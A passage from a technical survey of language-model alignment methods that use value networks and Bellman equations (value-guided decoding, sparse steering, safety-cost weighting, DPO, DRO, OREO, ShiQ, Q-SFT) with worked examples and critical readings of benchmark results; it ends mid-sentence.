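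In a chat task, GPT-4 chose VAS's responses over DPO's 55% of the time and rated them about equal to best-of-128's. PPO did badly, but this is weak evidence about PPO in general because the researchers couldn't get it to train stably despite trying three codebases and more than 20 settings. On MT-Bench, a separate set of conversations, VAS scored 4.29, DPO 3.91 and the reference model 3.38.

Han and colleagues report at least a sixfold saving in compute over best-of-128. The formulas above give a similar figure if we use parameter counts as a rough measure of compute. Scoring 20 candidates with a 7-billion-parameter value network takes $7+20\times7=147$ units per token, while writing 128 summaries and scoring them with a 0.8-billion-parameter reward model takes $128\times(7+0.8)\approx1{,}000$.

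By the same measure, VAS takes 21 times as much computation to run as PPO or DPO, which need no more than ordinary sampling. The row for PPO with tree search is therefore the fairer comparison, because its settings matched the computation that VAS used. In that row, the preference for VAS falls to 57%. A smaller value network reduces the computation VAS needs. With 1 billion parameters and 20 candidates, VAS would take about four times as much as ordinary sampling. In the chat task, VAS with a network of that size still won 68% of comparisons with the reference model, though it did worse than with larger networks.

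A separate value network can also guide a model whose weights are not public. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, was available only through a paid interface, which could return the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. Han and colleagues collected 8,000 of its attempts to use a home-search tool, labelled each as a success or a failure, and trained a 1-billion-parameter value network on them. At each token, the software combined the five probabilities with the network's values and chose the token with the highest total. The success rate rose from 17.4% to 27.9% when the prompt only described the tool, and from 62.8% to 84.5% when it also included a worked example. The method works only while the provider reveals those probabilities, and it cannot choose a token outside the top five.

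### Searching over steps of reasoning

OREO, a method from Wang and colleagues, trains a language model and a value network together on logged solutions. Beam search then uses the value network without further training. In one problem about a girl's savings, the estimated value fell from 0.82 to 0.39 after a wrong step. A search with several alternatives at that point would probably drop the wrong step.

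With $B=7$, beam search raised accuracy by a relative 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on 500 problems from MATH, compared with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on the full MATH test, so if it did about as well on the 500 problems, the gain there was around nine percentage points.

Greedy decoding generates one solution, while this search considers 49 candidates at every step. Comparing the search with another method that uses the same amount of computation would better show how much the value network helps. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, taking the most common of eight answers raised another model's accuracy on GSM8K by nearly 17 points without a value network.

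Beam search also requires being able to abandon a step. An agent in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, can't carry out several actions and then keep the best, because each action changes the room. Wang and colleagues instead had the agent sample several possible actions at each turn and carry out only the one with the highest value. Success rates rose quickly with the number of samples and levelled off at about five samples.

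### Why reward models misjudge unfinished text

Training a separate value network may seem unnecessary, because a reward model can read any text, including half a sentence. A method called ARGS does exactly this and puts the reward model's score for the unfinished text into the exponent in place of a value. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, show what is wrong with it. A typical reward model $r_\phi$ learns from pairs of complete responses, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, with the loss

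$$-\ln\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

This loss doesn't include unfinished text, so a model can minimise the loss while giving prefixes any scores. In their extreme example, the reward model scores every unfinished text 0 and every finished text correctly, so guidance has no effect until the last token. Real networks generalise to prefixes, but often in the wrong way. For example, "It depends" is a good way to start a reply to a customer, even though it is a poor complete reply. Training on complete replies doesn't teach a reward model to score it as a start.

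They fix this by also training on prefixes, giving each one the label of the response it came from. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores then determines the probability that the response containing the first is preferred to the response containing the second. The scores are no longer arbitrary, but the resulting policy isn't the KL-regularised optimum. Rashid and colleagues show that each token's probability is proportional to the ratio of two optimal policies, one for texts of the current length and one for texts a token shorter. The scores also depend on how the writers of the preference data continued their prefixes, which may differ from how the steered model would continue them. In tests with two language models on three datasets, the method outperformed ARGS and controlled decoding and performed about as well as PPO and DPO.

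Transfer Q\*, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues, avoids the problem by finishing the text before scoring it. At every position, it takes ten candidate tokens, has an already aligned model complete the response after each, and scores the completions with the reward model. It doesn't need to train a value network, but a 100-token response requires about 50,000 tokens of completions, roughly 500 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Each candidate's value is also very noisy because it comes from a single completion.

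If the available model was aligned to a different reward, $r_{\text{BL}}$, the method corrects for the difference. Suppose that model, $\pi_{\text{BL}}$, is the KL-regularised optimum for $r_{\text{BL}}$. The optimum for the target reward $r$ is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{BL}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\text{BL}}(x,y)}{\eta}\right),$$

so Chakraborty and colleagues weight each completion by the ratio between the two policies. They also bound the reward lost compared with the best possible response by at most $\eta$ times the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference model. If the reference model writes the best response once in a million attempts and $\eta=0.1$, the bound is 1.4, which tells us nothing about a reward between 0 and 1.

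GPT-4 judged Transfer Q\* at least as good as controlled decoding in 65–67% of comparisons. This figure includes ties, so two equally good methods would score above 50%. The tests used an approximation of controlled decoding without its trained component, because the original code wasn't available. The result therefore doesn't show that Transfer Q\* beats a properly trained value network.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* contains a more recent comparison, with every token steered. A separate reward model scored the responses to 100 harmful requests and 100 general instructions, and higher scores are better:

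| Source of the values | Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | Qwen3-1.7B, general | Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | Llama-3.2-1B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −6.5 | 1.8 | −21.2 | −18.0 |
| ARGS | −3.5 | −9.6 | −17.3 | −18.1 |
| Transfer Q\* | −4.5 | −2.9 | −18.4 | −18.7 |
| Value network, every prefix fitted to the reward | 13.0 | 3.1 | −6.4 | −12.4 |
| Value network, average over prefixes fitted | 16.3 | 5.5 | −3.8 | −8.5 |

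On general instructions, ARGS and Transfer Q\* made both models worse, while the trained value networks improved them. The trained networks had an advantage, because their labels came from a reward model with 8 billion parameters and the other two methods used smaller reward models. Still, this is good evidence for learning values from a fixed log, because the networks trained on about 117,000 prompt-response pairs from existing datasets rather than on text newly generated by the steered models.

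The network in the last row is trained under a looser condition than usual, because only the average of its predictions over a response has to match the reward. This doesn't determine the value of any single prefix, so the network's scores may not be expected rewards, though they are evidently useful. The paper criticizes ordinary regression for giving all the prefixes of a response the same label, but with enough data those labels average out to the correct values.

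### Steering only the uncertain tokens

The preceding text nearly determines most tokens in a sentence. If the reference model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the second needs a value higher by $\eta\ln99\approx4.6\eta$ to match the first. Scoring tokens at such positions rarely changes the output, and when it does, the cause may be a large error in the values.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* therefore proposes reweighting tokens only where the entropy of the reference model's next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was usually about 1, roughly the entropy of an even choice among three tokens. Choosing positions by entropy worked better overall than steering random positions, the first few tokens, or positions where the model attended to distant text. Steering only the first few tokens was competitive for harmful requests,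 where the start of a reply often determines whether the model complies, but it did worse on general instructions.

In nearly every test, the best results came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Qwen3-4B, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, had an average score on general instructions of 2.4 without steering, 9.7 with every token steered and 11.1 with only the uncertain ones steered. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 10.1. On harmful requests, sparse steering was slightly worse than steering every token for all three models in the same comparison, so its benefit there is that it takes less compute. Sparse steering also can't supply abilities the model lacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached only 1.4 on general instructions, while its instruction-tuned version scored 11.1.

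Steering about 20% of tokens typically matched best-of-8. The paper counts this as a fourfold reduction in compute, from 8 units to 2. Those figures leave out the language model's own pass for steering and the scoring of drafts for best-of-8. With ten candidates per steered token and equal-sized networks, the formulas above give about 3 units for steering and 16 for best-of-8, a somewhat larger reduction.

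Sparse steering can also improve the drafts that best-of-N chooses from. At matched quality on one GPU, the combination ran 5.5 to 18.9 times as fast as best-of-N alone because it needed far fewer drafts. It used about twice as much memory because the value network has to stay loaded beside the language model.

### Combining rewards

Someone who wants summaries that are both concise and accurate can train one value network for each quality and combine them during decoding. For one-step values, this is exact. They are averages over the reference model's continuations, so

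$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w_1r_1+w_2r_2\mid s]=w_1V_1(s)+w_2V_2(s),$$

and the user can change the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ without any retraining.

Soft values don't add up like this. Suppose that after some token, each of the reference model's continuations earns exactly one of two rewards, each half the time, so the total is always 1. At $\eta=0.25$, each reward has a soft value of 0.83 on its own, like token B in the earlier example, and these add up to 1.66. The sum is too high because each soft value is calculated as if later tokens will favour its own reward, and they can't favour both. Using one-step values loses some reward when there is a single goal, but makes it easier to combine several.

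Han and colleagues added the values for their three summary qualities with equal weights. This improved all three qualities and beat both PPO trained on the sum of the rewards and a model made by averaging the parameters of three separate PPO models. The PPO model trained on the summed rewards alternated between goals during training and ended up favouring one.

In experiments by Mudgal and colleagues, guiding the model towards helpful and harmless replies also made the replies longer. Adding a negative weight on length restored their original length, but they then won fewer comparisons with the unguided model. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came with the extra length, though the experiment can't show whether the judge liked longer replies regardless of content or found the additional words useful.

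### Setting the price of harm

The weights themselves still have to come from somewhere. For a reward $r$ and a safety cost $c$, people usually try several weights and keep one that looks right. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, instead let the user set a limit $b$ on the average cost and calculate the weight $\kappa$ that meets it:

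$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\kappa}[c(x,y)]=b,\qquad \pi_\kappa(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\kappa\,c(x,y)}{\eta}\right).$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write three responses: a harmful one with a reward and cost of 1, a careful one with a reward of 0.7 and no cost, and a refusal with a reward and cost of 0. At $\eta=0.25$ and $\kappa=0$, the steered model writes the harmful response 76% of the time. Raising $\kappa$ to about 0.63 lowers this to 20%.

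In practice, the reference model generates several responses to each prompt in a small calibration set. One model scores their reward and another scores their cost. Reweighting these responses gives an estimate of the average cost for any trial value of $\kappa$. Raising $\kappa$ never increases the average cost, because its derivative with respect to $\kappa$ is the negative of the variance of $c$ under $\pi_\kappa$, averaged over prompts and divided by $\eta$. Bisection therefore finds the right $\kappa$. If steering by reward alone already meets the limit, $\kappa$ is zero.

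The calculation is for complete responses drawn from $\pi_\kappa$. Chittepu and colleagues say it applies directly to best-of-N but is only a heuristic for tokenwise guidance. Even for best-of-N it is approximate, because the best-of-N policy depends on the number of drafts and only resembles $\pi_\kappa$. The limit applies to the average cost, so many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones.

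They tested the method on models with 3 billion parameters. With best-of-N, the calculated weight brought the average cost almost exactly to the limit. Smaller weights pushed the cost over the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Best-of-N also had the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that don't change the model's parameters, but a model fine-tuned with a safety constraint did better.

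Tokenwise guidance did poorly. In the main test on Llama, the scoring models rated responses from CD-Q, ARGS and the prefix-trained method of Rashid and colleagues as safer but less helpful than those of the unguided model. CD-Q's responses were the safest of the three. Chittepu and colleagues think the prefix-trained method did poorly because it assumes that every prefix should have the same label as its full response. This is at most part of the reason, because those labels average out with enough data. Chittepu and colleagues had to write their own version of CD-Q, so its scores may not reflect how well the original performs.

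When GPT-4o-mini judged the same responses, changing $\kappa$ made almost no difference to its ratings of best-of-N. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models, so it may have been rating overall quality both times. Chittepu and colleagues recommend relying on the scoring models for this reason. But the flat ratings could also mean that the change in cost scores, which the method controls precisely, corresponds to only a small change in the text. Human ratings of the same responses would help decide between these explanations.

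## Putting Bellman equations into the model's own weights

A value network that guides decoding has to run alongside the language model for every token. Other methods use the Bellman equation only during training, to change the language model's own weights, and most then sample from that model as usual. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs, is the best-known example.

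### One equation for every token

Within a single response, the KL-regularised optimum gives each token a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}$, where $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s')$ and $V$ is the soft value. Taking logarithms gives the *soft Bellman consistency equation*:

$$V(s)-V(s')=r(s,a)-\eta\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

Wang and colleagues show that, conversely, a policy and a value function that satisfy this equation for every state and token must be optimal. We can therefore train a model to satisfy the equation by penalising any difference between its two sides.

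If we add up the equation over all the tokens of a response, every value cancels except the one at the prompt:

$$V(x)=r(x,y)-\eta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This is the equation behind the update that Cao and colleagues analyse, and its right-hand side is the same for every response to a prompt. In the A/B example with $\eta=0.25$, it is 0.74 for all three responses:

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | η × log-ratio | Reward minus η × log-ratio |
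|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 50% | 28% | −0.14 | 0.74 |
| B good | 1 | 25% | 70% | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| B bad | 0 | 25% | 1.3% | −0.74 | 0.74 |

The behaviour policy does not appear in the equation, so the same condition applies to a response whether a customer-service agent or another model wrote it. The behaviour policy still affects training because it determines which responses are in the log and how often they appear.

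The equation also gives a bad response a definite target probability. Plain REINFORCE on fixed data keeps lowering the probability of "B bad" towards zero, but minimizing the squared error in this equation stops lowering it at 1.3%.

$V(x)$ is hard to compute because it depends on every response the reference model could write. The methods differ mainly in how they deal with this unknown value.

### DPO: cancelling the value with a pair

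Wang and colleagues show how DPO follows from the summed equation. Rearranging it gives the reward as $r(x,y)=V(x)+\eta\ln(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. DPO then assumes the *Bradley–Terry model* of preferences, in which people prefer response $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $V(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences gives the loss

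$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\eta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\eta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Training needs no reward model or value network, only the model itself and a frozen copy of the reference model.

The result depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Clavier and colleagues tested DPO on a choice among three options with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. With a uniform reference policy and $\eta=0.5$, the optimal policy chooses the best option about 71% of the time. In their simulated comparisons, the option with the higher reward always won, whereas under Bradley–Terry the best option would beat the second-best only 62% of the time. DPO converged to the wrong policy because, with preferences this consistent, its loss keeps falling as the probability of the best option rises past 71%.

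Contrastive policy gradient (CoPG) avoids this problem by using the rewards themselves. It takes two scored responses to the same prompt, computes each one's reward minus $\eta$ times its log-ratio, and minimises the squared difference between the two results. The value still cancels, and the sizes of the rewards now matter as well as their order. In the same test, CoPG found the optimal policy.

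Wang and colleagues object that DPO needs pairs of responses, which are unnatural for mathematics, where a program can score each solution separately. They also object that DPO treats all the tokens of a response alike. This second problem comes from learning with limited data rather than from DPO's target. The probabilities of complete responses determine the probability of every token, so a model that fit the target perfectly for whole responses would also be right for each token. But DPO can't identify which line was wrong from a single failed solution.

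DPO copes better with old data than some simpler methods. When Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on increasingly outdated solutions to school mathematics problems, REINFORCE got much worse and PPO stopped improving. DPO did better than both, but much worse than the team's own method, TOPR.

### DRO: learning the value for single responses

Most chat logs contain only one response to each prompt, so there is no pair to cancel the value. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), the method of Richemond and colleagues, trains a value network $V_\phi$ alongside the policy and minimises

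$$\left(r(x,y)-\eta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-V_\phi(x)\right)^2.$$

If the log covers exactly the responses the reference model can write, the loss has only one minimum, which is the optimal policy together with its soft value.

The value makes rewards comparable between prompts. Suppose a reply gets a thumbs-up, worth 1, and $\eta=0.25$. If the prompt's value is 0.9, the loss is lowest when the reply is about 1.5 times as probable as under the reference model. If the prompt's value is 0.2, the loss is lowest when the reply is about 25 times as probable, because a thumbs-up is less expected there.

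With one response per prompt, $V_\phi$ has to estimate each prompt's value from similar prompts. A network that memorised each prompt could set $V_\phi(x)$ equal to the logged reward, which would bring the loss to zero without changing the policy. A second response to the same prompt prevents this, unless both responses have the same reward.

The value network also requires a lot of computing resources. Clavier and colleagues report that Richemond and colleagues got worse results when the policy and value network shared parameters, so DRO needs a separate value network. It must also scale the policy and value updates differently.

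### OREO: a value for every token

OREO, the method of Wang and colleagues, applies the summed equation from every token onward instead of only from the prompt. Let $R_t$ be the reward still to come at step $t$, and let

$$D_t=\sum_{i\ge t}\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

be the sum of the remaining log-ratios. For a response of $T$ tokens, training works as follows:

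1. Score the response, compute its probabilities under the current model and the reference model, and have the value network estimate $V_\phi(s_t)$ for every prefix.
2. Update the value network with the loss $\frac1T\sum_t\big(V_\phi(s_t)-R_t+\eta D_t\big)^2$.
3. Update the language model with

$$\frac1T\sum_t\left(V_\phi(s_t)-R_t+\eta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sg}[D_{t+1}]\right)^2+\alpha\,L_{\text{reg}}.$$

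The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for *stop-gradient*: the update treats the bracketed quantity as a constant. Without it, the update could adjust the last token's log-ratio through all $T$ squares but the first token's through only one, so late tokens would dominate. $L_{\text{reg}}$ is the average KL divergence from the reference model at the logged positions, and it helps stabilise training.

Apart from $L_{\text{reg}}$, each update changes the log-probability of token $a_t$ in proportion to $R_t-\eta D_t-V_\phi(s_t)$, which is how much better the rest of the response turned out than the value network predicted. In the problem about a girl's savings, a wrong step lowered the estimated value from 0.82 to 0.39. If the final answer is wrong and the log-ratios are still near zero, this difference is about −0.82 for the tokens before and within the wrong step, and about −0.39 for those after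 it. The update from this one solution therefore penalises the correct opening more than the text after the mistake.

Credit assignment comes from averaging over many solutions. If the values are accurate success rates, 82% of the solutions with the same opening succeed, and each gives the opening a push of +0.18. The other 18% each give it a push of −0.82, so the average is zero. Solutions that contain the wrong step succeed only 39% of the time, so its tokens get an average push of −0.43. The value network allows this averaging across solutions that are similar but not identical.

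Wang and colleagues also tried two other versions. The step-level version treats a line or sentence of reasoning as one action, whose probability is the product of its token probabilities. The response-level version updates the policy using only the equation at the prompt, as DRO does. On mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the step-level version did about as well as the token-level one, and slightly better on GSM8K. The response-level version did worse than both.

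For the main tests, they sampled solutions to the training problems and gave each a reward of 1 or 0 for its final answer. There were ten solutions per problem for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. For DeepSeekMath-7B, they sampled 16 and kept at most four correct and four incorrect ones. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, MiniCPM-2B made five attempts at each training task. These are accuracy and success rates without search, in percent:

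| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B | MATH, 7B | ALFWorld, new rooms | ALFWorld, familiar rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 | 67.2 | 62.9 |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 | 68.7 | 79.3 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 | – | – |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 | 79.1 | 80.7 |

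*Rejection sampling* here is another name for filtered fine-tuning, and KTO is a relative of DPO that accepts unpaired responses. OREO scores highest in every column, which is better evidence of its advantage than any single gap. It completed 13 more of the 134 tasks in new ALFWorld rooms than DPO did, and two more of the 140 tasks in familiar rooms than rejection sampling did. Wang and colleagues attribute OREO's better results in new rooms to learning from failed attempts, which rejection sampling discards.

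Some of the gap may come from training settings. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, OREO's learning rate was ten times DPO's and a hundred times KTO's. Different losses need different rates, but KTO scored barely differently from supervised fine-tuning, as we would expect if its rate were too low. Small differences in the algorithm can matter too. Wang and colleagues reproduced DQO, whose objective is very similar to OREO's, and it scored 75.1% on GSM8K and 49.4% on MATH, close to DPO.

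At the exact optimum, the language model's log-ratios would contain the same information as the value network. The value of a reasoning step, meaning the change in $V$ over the step, would equal $\eta$ times the sum of the step's log-ratios. In the examples that Wang and colleagues examined, the log-ratios gave much smaller differences, and on one competition problem they ranked the wrong step higher, while the value network ranked the steps correctly. The researchers suggest the value network has an advantage because it takes the new step's text as input, whereas a language model has to compute the probabilities of all the next tokens from one internal vector.

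Incomplete training may be a simpler explanation. OREO used $\eta=0.03$, so a step that lowers the value by 0.43 would have to become about 1.7 million times less probable than under the reference model. A single pass over the data is unlikely to change the probability that much, whereas the value network only has to output a lower number.

### ShiQ: storing the value in the logits

Clavier and colleagues designed ShiQ, short for Shifted-Q, to do without the value network. It relies on the *logits* $\ell(s,a)$, the scores that a language model computes before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

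$$\ln\pi_\ell(a\mid s)=\ell(s,a)-v_\ell(s),\qquad v_\ell(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{\ell(s,a)}.$$

Adding 5 to every logit at a position raises $v_\ell(s)$ by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each position therefore has one number that does not affect the policy, and ShiQ uses it to store the value.

The simplest approach would be to train the logits to be Q-values. But the optimal policy multiplies $e^{Q/\eta}$ by the reference model's probabilities, so both models would have to run whenever someone generated text. Clavier and colleagues therefore fold the reference model into the logits by defining $g(s,a)=Q(s,a)/\eta+\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$. An ordinary softmax over $g$ gives the optimal policy, and the soft Bellman equation becomes

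$$\eta\,g(s,a)=r(s,a)+\eta\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)+\eta\,v_g(s').$$

This creates a problem at the start of training. If every reward is zero, the reference model is already optimal and training should not change it. But the equation fails for the reference model's logits, because $v_{\text{ref}}(s)$ and $v_{\text{ref}}(s')$ usually differ. Training would begin by changing the logits to make these numbers consistent, even though they have no meaning as values, and this could disturb the policy.

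The next change shifts the equation so that it concerns only differences from the reference model:

$$\eta\big(\ell(s,a)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)=r(s,a)+\eta\big(v_\ell(s')-v_{\text{ref}}(s')\big).$$

With zero rewards, the reference logits now satisfy the equation exactly. The shift adds the same amount to every logit at a given position, so the optimal policy does not change.

The last change makes the reward reach early tokens faster. A one-step equation passes a reward at the end of a text back by one token per update, so in a lookup table it would take 200 updates to reach the start of a 200-token response. ShiQ sums the equation from every token to the end, as OREO does, and minimises

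$$\sum_t\left(R_t-\eta D_t-\eta\big(v_\ell(s_t)-v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big)\right)^2.$$

This is OREO's equation with $\eta(v_\ell-v_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the value network. Training needs only the model and the frozen reference model.

Clavier and colleagues trained Cohere's 7-billion-parameter Command R7B model on logged responses from preference datasets. On prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions with rated answers, ShiQ earned about as much reward as CoPG, although CoPG could compare two responses to each prompt. DPO earned similar rewards but moved much further from the reference model. On conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, ShiQ again matched CoPG, and both earned more reward than DPO.

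ShiQ also did better there than a method labelled DRO, but this version had no value network and instead minimised how much the reward minus $\eta$ times the log-ratio varied. The comparison therefore shows little about the original DRO.

The multi-turn test was BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls software functions over several turns and can earn a reward at each one. ShiQ earned more reward than multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG. Clavier and colleagues attribute this to its use of information about when each reward arrived. They trained on 160 examples and tested on 40, so a few examples could change the result noticeably.

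Clavier and colleagues tested the method with parts removed. Without the shift, the loss started higher and the final rewards were lower in both the single-turn and multi-turn tests. Without the multi-step sum, the reward did not spread well through single-turn responses. They did not test the method without the reference model folded in, because of the computation it would take.

### Q-SFT: storing values as probabilities

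Q-SFT, introduced by Hong and colleagues, keeps the cross-entropy loss of supervised fine-tuning but trains token probabilities to represent Q-values. If the loss gives a logged token weight $w$ and spreads the remaining $1-w$ over other tokens, the fitted probability of the logged token is approximately $\mu(a\mid s)\,w$. When $w$ is the token's Q-value, dividing the fitted probability by $\mu(a\mid s)$ approximately recovers that value.

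For each logged token, the loss is

$$-w\ln p_\theta(a\mid s)-\frac{1-w}{|\mathcal A|-1}\sum_{a'\ne a}\ln p_\theta(a'\mid s),\qquad w=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\frac{\bar p_\theta(a'\mid s')}{\mu(a'\mid s')},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\bar p_\theta$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model. A fine-tuned model that imitates the log supplies $\mu$.

In the soup example, dividing the scores by 10 puts them between 0 and 1. After "Surprisingly", 20% of the writers chose "smoky", which has a value of 1, so its learned probability is about 0.2. Dividing that probability by the share of writers who chose "smoky" gives 1 as the value of continuing from "Surprisingly". The same calculation gives 0.6 for "Pleasantly". Half the writers chose each opening, so the learned probabilities are about 0.5 for "Surprisingly" and 0.3 for "Pleasantly". The remaining 0.2 is spread over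 the vocabulary.

Values can serve as weights only if they lie between 0 and 1, so Hong and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1. They point out that rescaling rewards doesn't change the best policy. But penalties, such as −1 for each wrong guess in Wordle, also have to become non-negative. Adding 1 to the reward for every guess would achieve this, but without discounting, a slow win would then be worth as much as a fast one.

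They state that the learned probability is a cautious estimate of the best achievable value:

$$\mu(a\mid s)\,Q^*(s,a)\;\le\;p_\theta(a\mid s)\;\le\;Q^*(s,a),$$

for tokens with $Q^*(s,a)\ge1/(|\mathcal A|-1)$. The upper bound holds for the last token of a text but can fail earlier. Suppose a vocabulary has 101 tokens, all with a value of 0.5. Spreading the leftover weight gives even the rarest token a learned probability of about 0.005. If that token's probability under $\mu$ is 0.0001, dividing gives a value of about 50, and the maximum passes this on to the previous token. The target is only safe if the maximum excludes very rare tokens or the training code limits its size.

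To generate text, Q-SFT combines the imitation model with the learned probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p_\theta(a\mid s)}{\eta}\right).$$

Q-SFT therefore avoids adding new output heads to a language model, but it still has to run two models for every token.

The exponent also contains $p_\theta$ rather than $p_\theta/\mu$, so common tokens get an advantage unrelated to their value. Suppose 90% of the soup descriptions had begun with "Pleasantly". Its learned probability would be about 0.54, compared with 0.1 for "Surprisingly", although "Surprisingly" has the higher value. At $\eta=1$, the rule would lower the probability of "Surprisingly" from 10% to about 7%, whereas using the true values would raise it to 14%. Clavier and colleagues object more generally that Q-SFT's theory does not guarantee the optimal policy even under ideal conditions.

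Q-SFT nevertheless did well in the experiments that compared ILQL with supervised fine-tuning, and in WebShop, an online shopping task. As a further comparison, Hong and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5, or GPT-4V for ALFWorld, to reason before each action:

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Earlier value-based method | Q-SFT | Prompted larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 |
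| Wordle | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 | −4.96 |
| Twenty Questions | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 | −13.2 |
| ALFWorld, average success | 13.7% | 9.5% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| WebShop | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The earlier method is ILQL for every task except WebShop, where it is an offline version of ArCHer. Q-SFT beats supervised fine-tuning on all five tasks and isn't clearly behind ILQL on any of them. The chess and Wordle models started from random weights, so pretraining can't explain the lead over ILQL at chess. On the other three tasks, better use of pretraining may have helped.

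On chess and ALFWorld, Q-SFT improved on imitation but did not clearly match the players that produced the data. The logged chess games had an average return of 0.21, higher than that of any trained model. The ALFWorld log had a success rate of 34%, also higher than Q-SFT's average, although the mix of tasks may have been different.

### Targets, networks and credit

| Method | Target policy | Source of the value | Networks in training | Networks to generate text | Reward assigned to |
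|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL-regularised optimum | Cancels within a pair | 2 | 1 | Whole response |
| DRO | KL-regularised optimum | Value network | 3 | 1 | Whole response |
| OREO | KL-regularised optimum | Value network | 3 | 1 | Tokens or steps |
| ShiQ | KL-regularised optimum | Logits | 2 | 1 | Tokens |
| Q-SFT | Log's policy, reweighted by estimates of the best values | Token probabilities | 3 | 2 | Tokens |

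OREO and ShiQ compare each token's value with the complete reward that followed it. Q-SFT instead bootstraps each token's value from the next token's, so it can in principle combine the good parts of different dialogues. However, this makes rewards spread slowly to earlier tokens, a problem ShiQ's multi-step sum avoids.

The evidence conflicts on whether assigning credit to individual tokens helps. OREO's response-level version was clearly worse at mathematics, but ShiQ's response-level version matched the full method on ratings of single replies. In the function-calling test, a version with one squared term per turn also matched the full method, so the timing of rewards mattered there but token-level credit did not. One explanation is that a single wrong line can ruin a mathematical solution, while a rating of helpfulness usually reflects the whole reply. Nobody has tested this by running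 both methods on the same tasks.

The consistency equation for each separate text assumes that the next state is certain, but in dialogue the other speaker's reply is random. A random rating at the end is harmless because the squared error averages over it. But if the model writes more after a random reply, its later log-ratios appear in the same squared term as the randomness of that reply. Training can then reduce the loss by distorting the model's later choices to offset that randomness. Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is biased in this case. OREO's stop-gradient should prevent the distortion, because a token's update cannot change the log-ratios that come after it.

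### Later results

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, simplified the approach further. Their method, TBRM, treats the logits as Q-values with the reference model folded in, adds up the errors in the Bellman equation over the whole response, and squares the total once:

$$\left(v_\ell(x)+\ln\frac{\pi_\ell(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

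This is a response-level version of ShiQ without the shift. Yuan and colleagues prove that it approaches the KL-regularised optimum using data from any policy, provided that transitions are deterministic and the model can represent the solution.

The TBRM experiments used responses that the model generated during training, so they don't measure how the method performs on a fixed log. On six mathematics benchmarks, TBRM scored 1.3 points higher on average than GRPO, an online method that compares several responses to the same prompt. It also outperformed PPO with 22.5% less training time and a third less GPU memory. These results suggest that large models can learn well from a Bellman equation without token-level credit, at least when they keep training on fresh responses.

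The most direct recent test on fixed data comes from Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*. Their method, CBPO, calculates the value of each prompt before training. The reference model writes $K$ responses, a program scores them, and their average of $e^{r/\eta}$ gives

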